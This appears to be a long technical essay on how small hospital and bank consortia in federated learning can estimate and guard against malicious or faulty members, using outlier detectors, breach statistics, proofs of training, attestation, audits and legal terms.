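1. The coordinator measures the angles between the participants' models and gives each model an outlier score, which is higher if its average angle to the others is large.
2. It sorts the scores and finds the largest gap between neighbouring ones.
3. It excludes every participant above the gap.

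A test of the new detector used ten participants and images of colorectal cancer tissue. When exactly three participants malfunctioned in a mixture of ways, Multi-Krum, set to exclude three, was 2.8% more accurate on average than the new detector. When four participants each had a 75% chance of malfunctioning in each round, the right number to exclude kept changing, and only the new detector handled this well.

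The second step is weak because a sorted list of different scores always has a largest gap. If six honest hospitals have scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.04, 1.05 and 1.09, the coordinator excludes the last one. As described, the method can never conclude that f is zero. Konstantin and colleagues also assume that malicious participants don't cooperate, and they divided the images among participants at random, so honest participants had nearly the same data. They recommend testing on more varied data next.

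### Why these error rates say little about six hospitals

*FIDELIS (2025)* reports a detector with an accuracy of about 95% to 100% after at least six epochs of training, tested with 50, 100 or 150 participants, a quarter of them malicious. In a federation of 100, a 5% error rate means the coordinator loses a few honest participants but has plenty left. But if six honest hospitals each face a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 26.5% chance that the detector flags at least one of them, and each false alarm removes a sixth of the membership.

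The share of malicious participants in the test matters too. Take the detection rate of 70% and the false-alarm rate of 3.3% from the digits test by Parsa and colleagues, and apply them to hospitals that each have a 5% chance of being malicious. The share of accusations that are correct is then

0.05 · 0.70 / (0.05 · 0.70 + 0.95 · 0.033) = 0.53,

so almost half the accused hospitals would be innocent.

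These rates are also unlikely to hold in a real consortium. Simulated participants are usually random slices of one dataset, so which one is wrongly flagged is more or less random. A real hospital has the same unusual patients in every round, so a detector that wrongly flags it once will probably do so again.

A consortium can't measure a detector's error rates accurately on its own members either. Suppose it runs a trial in which all six hospitals are honest and the detector clears every one. A detector that falsely accuses 39% of honest hospitals would pass this trial about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To measure how often the detector catches attackers, the consortium would have to stage attacks, and it would learn only about the attacks it had thought of.

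### From breach reports to a forecast

A consortium can still estimate f in advance, using official breach figures as a rough starting point. In its 2023 strategy paper on health-sector cybersecurity, the US Department of Health and Human Services counted 712 health data breaches affecting at least 500 people each in 2022, up from 369 in 2018. The count covers insurers, clinics and contractors as well as hospitals, so dividing it by the number of hospitals would not give a hospital's annual risk.

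A consortium of banks can roughly estimate the rate of serious security incidents among its members. When US bank regulators introduced a duty to report serious computer-security incidents in 2021, they expected about 150 a year. There were then about 5,000 federally insured banks, so this is roughly 3 incidents per 100 banks a year. But the rule also covers accidents, such as a failed system upgrade that locks out customers.

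Neither figure measures how often an attacker could send false updates. A breach of records can involve only a stolen laptop or one employee's email account. To corrupt a shared model, an intruder must also reach the training server or the data that feed it, be able to change something there, keep that access until training takes place, and have a reason to interfere. Most criminals who break into hospitals want money, which is hard to make by corrupting a tumour detector.

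On the other hand, breach reports leave out undetected intrusions, dishonest employees, and mistakes such as a miscoded data feed, all of which count towards f. If 3% of members suffer a serious intrusion each year and one intruder in ten reaches the training server, the risk from intruders is only 0.3% per member per year. A miscoded feed could easily be more likely than that, so a hospital's own record of data errors may be more useful for forecasting f than national crime figures.

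The forecast also needs a time period. A 5% annual risk for each member becomes 14% over three years. If intruders stay once they are in, a three-year project with six members has a 60% chance of having at least one malicious member by the end.

### Six members and one shared supplier

Suppose each of six sites has a 5% chance of being malicious during a training run, independently of the others. The 5% is an illustration, though not an absurd one given the figures above. The chance that all six are honest is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, and the chance that exactly one is malicious is 6 · 0.05 · 0.95⁵, or 23.2%. The first column of figures in the table comes from this calculation.

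The other two columns add a 2% chance that an attacker takes over a shared supplier and, through it, every member that depends on it.

| Malicious members | Independent risks only | Supplier shared by all six | Supplier shared by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 26.5% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| At least two | 3.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| At least three | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

Each row also gives the probability that a design limit is too low. For example, with f̂ = 1, the guarantee fails when two or more members are malicious.

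A supplier shared by all six members hardly changes the chance that at least one is malicious, but it makes a malicious half or majority about ten times as likely. Almost all of the 2.2% chance of that outcome comes from the supplier, because independent risks almost never produce three attackers among six members. A consortium that multiplies its members' separate risks together may therefore underestimate this chance by a factor of ten.

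How much a higher f̂ helps depends on how many members share the supplier. If two share it, raising f̂ from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of failure from 5.2% to 0.6%. If all six share it, the chance falls only to 2.2%, because no setting can protect a federation in which every member is malicious.

Large federations can predict the number of malicious members better than small ones, as long as the risks are independent. If each of 100 members has a 5% chance of being malicious, the number will probably be close to five, with only about a 1% chance that it exceeds ten. That forecast is almost enough to set the design limit. With six members at the same risk, the expected number is 0.3, which does not indicate any particular limit.

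Suppliers fail in ways that hit many institutions at once. In February 2024, a ransomware attack crippled Change Healthcare, a company that processes insurance claims for much of the US health system. The chief executive of its parent company told Congress that the attackers had used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals the next month, and 74% reported direct effects on patient care.

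But the attackers controlled the supplier's computers, not the hospitals'. They could have corrupted a federation only if Change Healthcare had hosted the federation's training servers or prepared its data. An accident at the security firm CrowdStrike that July is a closer parallel, because its software runs on customers' own machines. One faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at hospitals and banks. A crashed computer just drops out of training, but an attacker who controlled the update channel could have changed what those machines sent.

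The members of nearly every federation share at least one supplier, since they usually run the same training software. A malicious release of that software could make all of them Byzantine at once.

### Would a member cheat on purpose?

Some researchers consider deliberate attacks between institutions unrealistic. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) excludes arbitrary false updates in the cross-silo setting because the participants are trusted organisations under contract and their servers should be well protected. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critique of how researchers test attacks, also excludes arbitrary updates between institutions from the attacks it considers practical.

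These arguments are good reasons to think sabotage is unlikely. A hospital that signs a contract under its own name is easy for the other members to trace, and it could lose its reputation, its licence and future research partners, while an anonymous phone user risks nothing comparable.

But they do not show that f is zero, because f also counts members that are hacked or make honest mistakes. *Back to the Drawing Board* still treats data poisoning between institutions as practical, and "should be well protected" expresses a hope that the breach figures don't support.

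The same paper argues that realistic data-poisoning attackers control at most 0.1% of participants, while earlier studies assumed 20% to 50%. This is a fair criticism of research on phones. In a federation of six, one malicious member is already 17% of participants, so the malicious share is either zero or a level that would be implausibly high in a network of phones.

Competitors may also benefit from lowering each other's accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* describes a service provider that lowers a rival's accuracy from 85% to 78–82%. The rival has no benchmark, so it may believe that 82% is the best anyone can do.

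In a federation, the attacker normally gets the same damaged model as everyone else, which ought to discourage attacks. But with plain averaging, a bank can behave honestly until the last round, send a false update, and then subtract it from the average it gets back, as the fifth hospital could in the first example, leaving only its rivals with the damaged model. A robust rule makes this much harder because its result is not a simple sum that one member can undo.

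Members are more likely to be tempted to free-ride than to sabotage the model. A member that wants the shared model but does not want to pay for training or reveal anything about its customers can send back the model it received, which makes its update zero. If the fifth hospital does this, the average update is 0.88 instead of 1.1, so the model moves a fifth less in that round. The member does not mean to harm anyone and might describe its behaviour as caution about privacy, but it counts towards f because it has broken the protocol.

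### The case for zero, one or more

A consortium can reasonably assume f̂ = 0, and so use plain averaging, when its members' data differ a lot and a bad model would do little harm because nobody uses it for patients or payments yet. This relies on every member's staff, software and data feeds working properly for the whole run. If each of six members has a 5% risk of failure, at least one will fail in about one run in four.

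The case for f̂ = 1 is that when any member is malicious, usually only one is. In the example with independent risks, exactly one member is malicious in 88% of the runs with a malicious member. A limit of one also covers any single member, so nobody has to say in advance which partner they distrust.

If six members each have an independent 5% risk of failing, there is only a 3.3% chance that two or more will fail. A stronger reason to set f̂ = 2 is that two particular members could fail together, for example because they share an IT department or send their scans through the same conversion software.

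Members can list such connections far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an intrusion. If the largest group that could fail together has two of the six members, the consortium has a concrete reason to choose f̂ = 2. If it has three, no aggregation rule that relies only on updates can protect the other three members. The consortium then has to make that group smaller, for instance by moving one hospital's training server to a different host, or find evidence about its members other than their updates.

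## What can a hospital or bank consortium audit?

A consortium can check the steps that produce the updates as well as the updates themselves. A hospital collects records, labels them, reports how many it has, runs the training code and sends the result. Any of these steps can go wrong, and no single check covers them all.

| Link | What the consortium can check | Who can check it | What stays unseen |
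|---|---|---|---|
| Source records | whether a sample matches the hospital's own files | an inspector with access to patient files | errors already in those files |
| Labels | whether a second expert agrees | a clinician or fraud investigator | the truth where experts disagree |
| Declared sample size | the number of entries in the dataset | any member | whether each entry is a different, real patient |
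| Training code | whether the hospital ran the approved program | any member | flaws in the approved program |
| Computation | whether the update follows from the dataset | any member with a proof, or an auditor who repeats the run | whether the data are true |
| Message sent | whether the coordinator used the update it received | any member | how the hospital produced the update |

### Fixing the data before training starts

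A hospital that can change its records between rounds can tailor them to the current model. To prevent this, the consortium can ask each hospital for a commitment, a short code that the hospital calculates from its data and publishes before training. The code hides the records, but if the hospital later changes them, the code will no longer match.

One common method uses hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code that changes completely if any part of the input changes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes the procedure for sound recordings:

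1. Compute a hash for each recording from its identifier, its label and its files.
2. Hash the results in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains.
3. Publish this last hash in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

If anyone later flips a single label, the final hash will no longer match the published one. A hospital with 199 records can also prove that one record belongs to the committed set by revealing that record and at most eight hashes, but none of the other records.

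Medical tables need an extra precaution because hashes protect only data that are hard to guess (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*). A heart-disease record contains only a few numbers, so an outsider could hash every plausible combination until one matches. The hospital can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

A commitment can also fix the declared sample size if it covers the number of entries. The Swiss heart hospital would then need 457 entries to back a claim of 457 records, so it could no longer take control of the weighted median just by declaring that number. It could still copy old records or invent patients. Copies turn up even in ordinary research data. Malkani found 49 pairs of identical image files in the skin-lesion dataset. Comparing hashes exposes exact copies, but not an image cropped by one pixel. The secret random numbers also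 hide copies from the other members, so an auditor has to look for them inside the hospital.

Someone other than the hospital could vouch for the records. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes proofs that a model was trained on a dataset signed by a recognised authority. The records are then only as trustworthy as the authority's checks, and for most patient records the hospital is the only body that could sign.

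### Proving that an update follows from the data

The earlier zero-knowledge proofs limited the length of a hidden update. The same technique can cover the whole training step. The hospital proves that it knows a dataset D and a secret random number r for which

C = Com(D; r) and Δ = Train(w, D, s).

Here C is the published commitment, Com is the procedure for calculating it, w is the current shared model, s is a random seed that the consortium chose, and Δ is the hospital's update. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the building blocks. In a federation, they would fit together like this:

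1. The hospital commits to its records before the first round.
2. In each round, the coordinator sends the model and the seed. The seed fixes the order in which the program uses the records, so the hospital cannot choose a convenient order.
3. The hospital trains the model and keeps every intermediate value.
4. It proves that these values fit together. Most of the work in a neural network consists of long sums of products, and a series of random challenges exposes a false sum with overwhelming probability. For functions such as exponentials, the hospital proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.
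5. The coordinator checks the proof, usually within seconds, and rejects the update if the check fails.

Such a proof can confirm that a gradient was computed correctly from the committed record, but not that the record is accurate. For the 63-year-old heart patient from the discussion of secrecy, the gradient for age was −25.2 with the correct label. If the hospital changes the label to "healthy", the error becomes 0.6 and the gradient becomes 0.6 × 63 = 37.8, which moves the model in the wrong direction. Both gradients come with a valid proof because each follows correctly from the record the hospital committed.

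The error always lies between −1 and 1, so if the proof also requires every age to be between 0 and 120, no dataset can produce an age gradient beyond 120 in either direction, and a gradient of a million would fail. The proof therefore stops the hospital from sending arbitrary gradients, but the hospital can still poison its data. Boudou and colleagues make the same point and conclude that a federation needs robust aggregation as well as proofs.

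This helps, since poisoned data add less instability than arbitrary updates do. But the consortium cannot tell from the proofs how many members are malicious. If all six hospitals in a federation supply valid proofs, anywhere from none to all six may have false data. A hospital with a miscoded scanner feed will pass every round. The limit of one half also remains, because attackers can reach it by running the training correctly on invented patient data.

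### What a proof of training costs

Proving that a model was trained correctly is already practical for the tables of numbers that many hospitals and banks use. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at JPMorgan, do this for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees. With 100 trees, a proof for a breast-cancer dataset of 569 patients took 19 minutes on a fast local network and 32 minutes on a slower long-distance one. A credit-default dataset with more than 50 times as many records took only 22 and 38 minutes. Each machine used a single processor thread.

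The proofs require 52 GB of traffic for the cancer data and 61 GB for the credit data, and they convince only the party that takes part in the exchange. If five other hospitals each wanted to check the cancer model, the total would be 260 GB. The method proves that one owner trained a complete model on one dataset, so a federation would have to adapt it to its own rounds.

Proof software can have loopholes. The arithmetic in these proofs wraps around at a fixed limit, as it does in secure aggregation. Melissaris and colleagues found that some earlier methods let a cheating prover exploit this to pass off the smaller of two numbers as the larger. A hospital could then use a worse decision tree than the training program would have produced and still pass the check. The researchers added tests that close this loophole.

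Proofs take much longer for neural networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports tens of seconds for a different system on a network with 10 million parameters.

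The largest models with proofs of training are language models. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves fine-tuning steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping the original model fixed and training only a small set of added parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, one step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would therefore need 34 to 69 hours of proving on one data-centre GPU. Xia and colleagues also list a newer design, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), at 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs.

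Liang and colleagues avoid most of this work by proving how well a finished model performs instead of how its owner trained it. The owner commits to the model before the auditor picks test cases, so the owner cannot adjust it to suit the test. The owner then proves the model's score on those cases. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained.

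A consortium could use this to test a member's local model without seeing it. But the member receives the test cases, so another hospital could not use its own confidential records as test cases. The score also covers only the chosen cases, so a model with a backdoor would pass unless one of them contained the trigger.

### Attesting which code ran

Some processors can vouch for the program they are running, which is much cheaper than a proof. This is called remote attestation, and it works as follows:

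1. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of it.
2. The processor signs the hash with a key tied to the chip.
3. The coordinator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

If the training code is public and always compiles to the same file, every member can calculate the correct hash. Imamura points out that if a supplier keeps the code secret, members learn only that a program with a certain hash is running. Imamura proposes running security tests on the secret code inside a protected processor, which signs the results. A supplier could run many tests and show only the favourable results, so members have to specify in advance which tests they want.

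An approved program can still go wrong after it starts, so *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording the training itself. A protected part of the processor logs the path the program takes through its code, the data it loads, the learning rate and the gradients. It signs this log together with the update and a random number the coordinator sent for that round, which prevents a participant from reusing an old report. The method can catch an intruder who alters data in memory during training, but it doesn't detect labels that were already wrong in the file. The tests ran on Raspberry Pi computers, which are far less powerful than a hospital's training server.

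Confidential computing causes a modest slowdown on current data-centre hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% when training models with about 40 billion parameters on eight GPUs. They work for a company in the confidential computing business, and they measured only speed, not security.

Many hospitals have older GPUs without this protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes letting such a GPU do the heavy computation while a protected processor recalculates random samples of it. This catches repeated cheating more reliably than a single false step. If the processor rechecks one step in ten, the chance that ten false steps all go undetected is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, but a single false step goes undetected 90% of the time. Under a weak aggregation rule, one false step may be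 enough to corrupt the shared model.

The protection attestation gives also depends on who has the machine. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers have moved towards fast designs that give up resistance to physical attacks. In a federation, the machine is usually in the server room of the hospital under audit, so attestation protects better against a remote intruder than against the hospital's own staff. Imamura advises placing the machine with a neutral host if its owner has a motive to cheat. For a hospital, that means sending patient records to an outside data centre, which many consortia chose federated learning to avoid.

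Attestation doesn't remove the danger from shared suppliers either. If an attacker gets malicious code into the approved release, all six hospitals will correctly report that they ran it. Attestation also adds another supplier they all depend on, the maker of the processor.

### Replaying a run from its logs

An auditor can also repeat a hospital's training and compare the result with the update the hospital sent. This requires a signed log of the starting model, code version, settings, random seed, data commitment and update. It also requires the training data, so only someone with permission to read the patient records can do it.

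The results may differ slightly even if everyone is honest, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers. Melissaris and colleagues note that the outcome can vary with the hardware and the compiler. An auditor must then accept small differences, and an attacker can hide a small change among them. Melissaris and colleagues avoid this problem by using whole-number arithmetic, and their accuracy stayed within one percentage point of standard XGBoost's.

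An auditor who replays only some rounds faces the same odds as the processor that rechecks random steps. But a small model takes little time to train, and even the largest of the heart-disease hospitals has only 199 training records, so the auditor may be able to repeat the entire run.

### Checking the coordinator's work

A signature on each update proves which hospital sent it. Members may also want to know that the coordinator used all the updates as agreed. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, designed a method for this:

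1. Each participant publishes a commitment to its update and sends the update itself to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator compares the direction of each update with that of the sum of all updates and drops those that differ too much.
3. It publishes the weighted average of the rest, with a proof that it calculated the directions, applied the threshold and averaged correctly.

The method uses a threshold rather than the median because the median requires sorting, which takes a lot of computation to prove. In tests, creating and checking the proofs took minutes, and accuracy under attack fell by less than 4% on average. The method assumes that at most half of the participants are malicious.

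The published proof doesn't reveal which updates the coordinator dropped or how many. This makes it harder for attackers to learn the threshold, but an honest hospital also can't tell from the proof whether the coordinator excludes it every round. A consortium could keep this information out of the proof and have the coordinator privately tell each hospital whether its own update was dropped.

*zkFL-Health* (2025) applies a similar idea to hospitals and assumes by default that they follow the protocol. Its proof covers the coordinator's calculation but not the hospitals' training.

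### Inspecting the records

Someone has to compare the data with a source outside the dataset, such as the original charts or scans, to check whether they are true. This check is more useful if the hospital commits to its dataset first and an inspector then draws entries at random to compare. The hospital cannot prepare a clean selection because it doesn't know which entries the inspector will draw.

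Suppose one of six hospitals has bad data and the consortium inspects two hospitals at random. Five of the 15 possible pairs include the bad hospital, so the inspectors miss it two times in three, even if they never make a mistake at the hospitals they visit.

| Hospitals inspected | Chance of missing the only bad one | Chance of missing both, if two are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 40% |
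| 3 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 7% |
| 5 | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

If each of six hospitals independently has a 5% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 26.5%. Faultless inspections of two hospitals that find nothing lower it only to 18.5%, because each of the other four still has a 5% chance of being malicious.

Real inspections can also miss false records. Suppose each hospital has 199 records, and ten of the bad hospital's records are false. An inspector who checks 20 of that hospital's records at random will miss all ten false ones 34% of the time. Since the inspector also has a two-in-three chance of visiting the wrong hospitals, the overall chance of finding any false records is only 22%.

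Finding a wrong record does not prove malice. If an honest hospital has miscoded four of its 199 records, a sample of 20 has a 35% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector needs to know how many errors are normal, and for some labels even experts disagree. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* describes an earlier test in which 20 neuroradiologists compared tumour outlines without knowing their source. On average, they rated a model's outlines above the reference outlines drawn by expert operators.

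The same paper gives a rare example from a working hospital federation. Its organisers discovered only after training that one site, with 46 cases, had problems with data quality. They believe the effect on the shared model was small because the site was small compared with the others, but they do not know how much better the model would have been without the bad data. In a federation of five, a single site would usually have much more weight.

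A small consortium can visit every member. Inspecting two of six hospitals a year in rotation covers all of them in three years, whereas choosing two at random each year would miss a permanently bad hospital 30% of the time over the same period. A dishonest hospital can work out from a fixed rotation when nobody will come, so some visits should be unannounced. An inspection covers only the data that exist at the time, and a new scanner feed can introduce errors the following week.

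### What federations agree on

Published guidance includes many of these controls, but not all. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Ellrott, Boutros and colleagues recommend a written agreement before a biomedical federation starts, covering who is responsible under data-protection law, who may see the code and the models, how members report incidents, and what happens when a patient or an institution withdraws. They also recommend audit trails and a plan for dealing with poisoning, including a return to an earlier model. Their list of terms for the agreement doesn't include a right to inspect another member's records.

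Some health networks check code before they run it. *Capability and accuracy of usual statistical analyses in a real-world setting* describes a trial network for joint statistical analysis in which every organisation holding data must test and approve custom functions before anyone installs them. Each hospital can therefore reject code, but it can't inspect the other hospitals' data.

Both documents are recommendations based on experience, and neither reports how many federations have signed or enforced such terms. There is even less evidence for banks. The fraud-detection trials described earlier cover technology and accuracy, but not whether one bank may examine another's transactions or fraud labels.

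### What the law requires

Laws on health data mainly govern how an organisation looks after its own records. In the US, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to protect electronic patient records from improper alteration and to log and examine activity in the systems that hold them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and secure. A hospital can satisfy these rules and still send a mislabelled dataset to the training program, for instance by converting diagnosis codes incorrectly.

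The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires training data for high-risk systems to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and it requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. AI in medical devices that need outside certification generally counts as high-risk, and so does credit scoring. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so many bank federations would fall outside these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a consortium has to check which of them already apply.

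The duties for high-risk systems fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. A consortium therefore has to decide which member or joint body will be the provider, and that provider must be responsible for the quality of training data it may never have seen.

Financial rules focus on suppliers and on the finished model. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have the right to inspect and audit technology suppliers that support critical functions. This right could cover a company that runs the coordinator, but a bank that only contributes updates is not obviously a supplier. In the US, 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to have their models, including purchased ones, validated by people who had not developed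 them. A bank can validate a shared model by comparing the model's predictions with the bank's own later fraud cases.

None of these provisions requires a proof of training or specifies how many malicious members a federation must withstand. They also don't give one hospital or bank a general right to inspect another's records, so a consortium that wants site visits has to write them into its contract.
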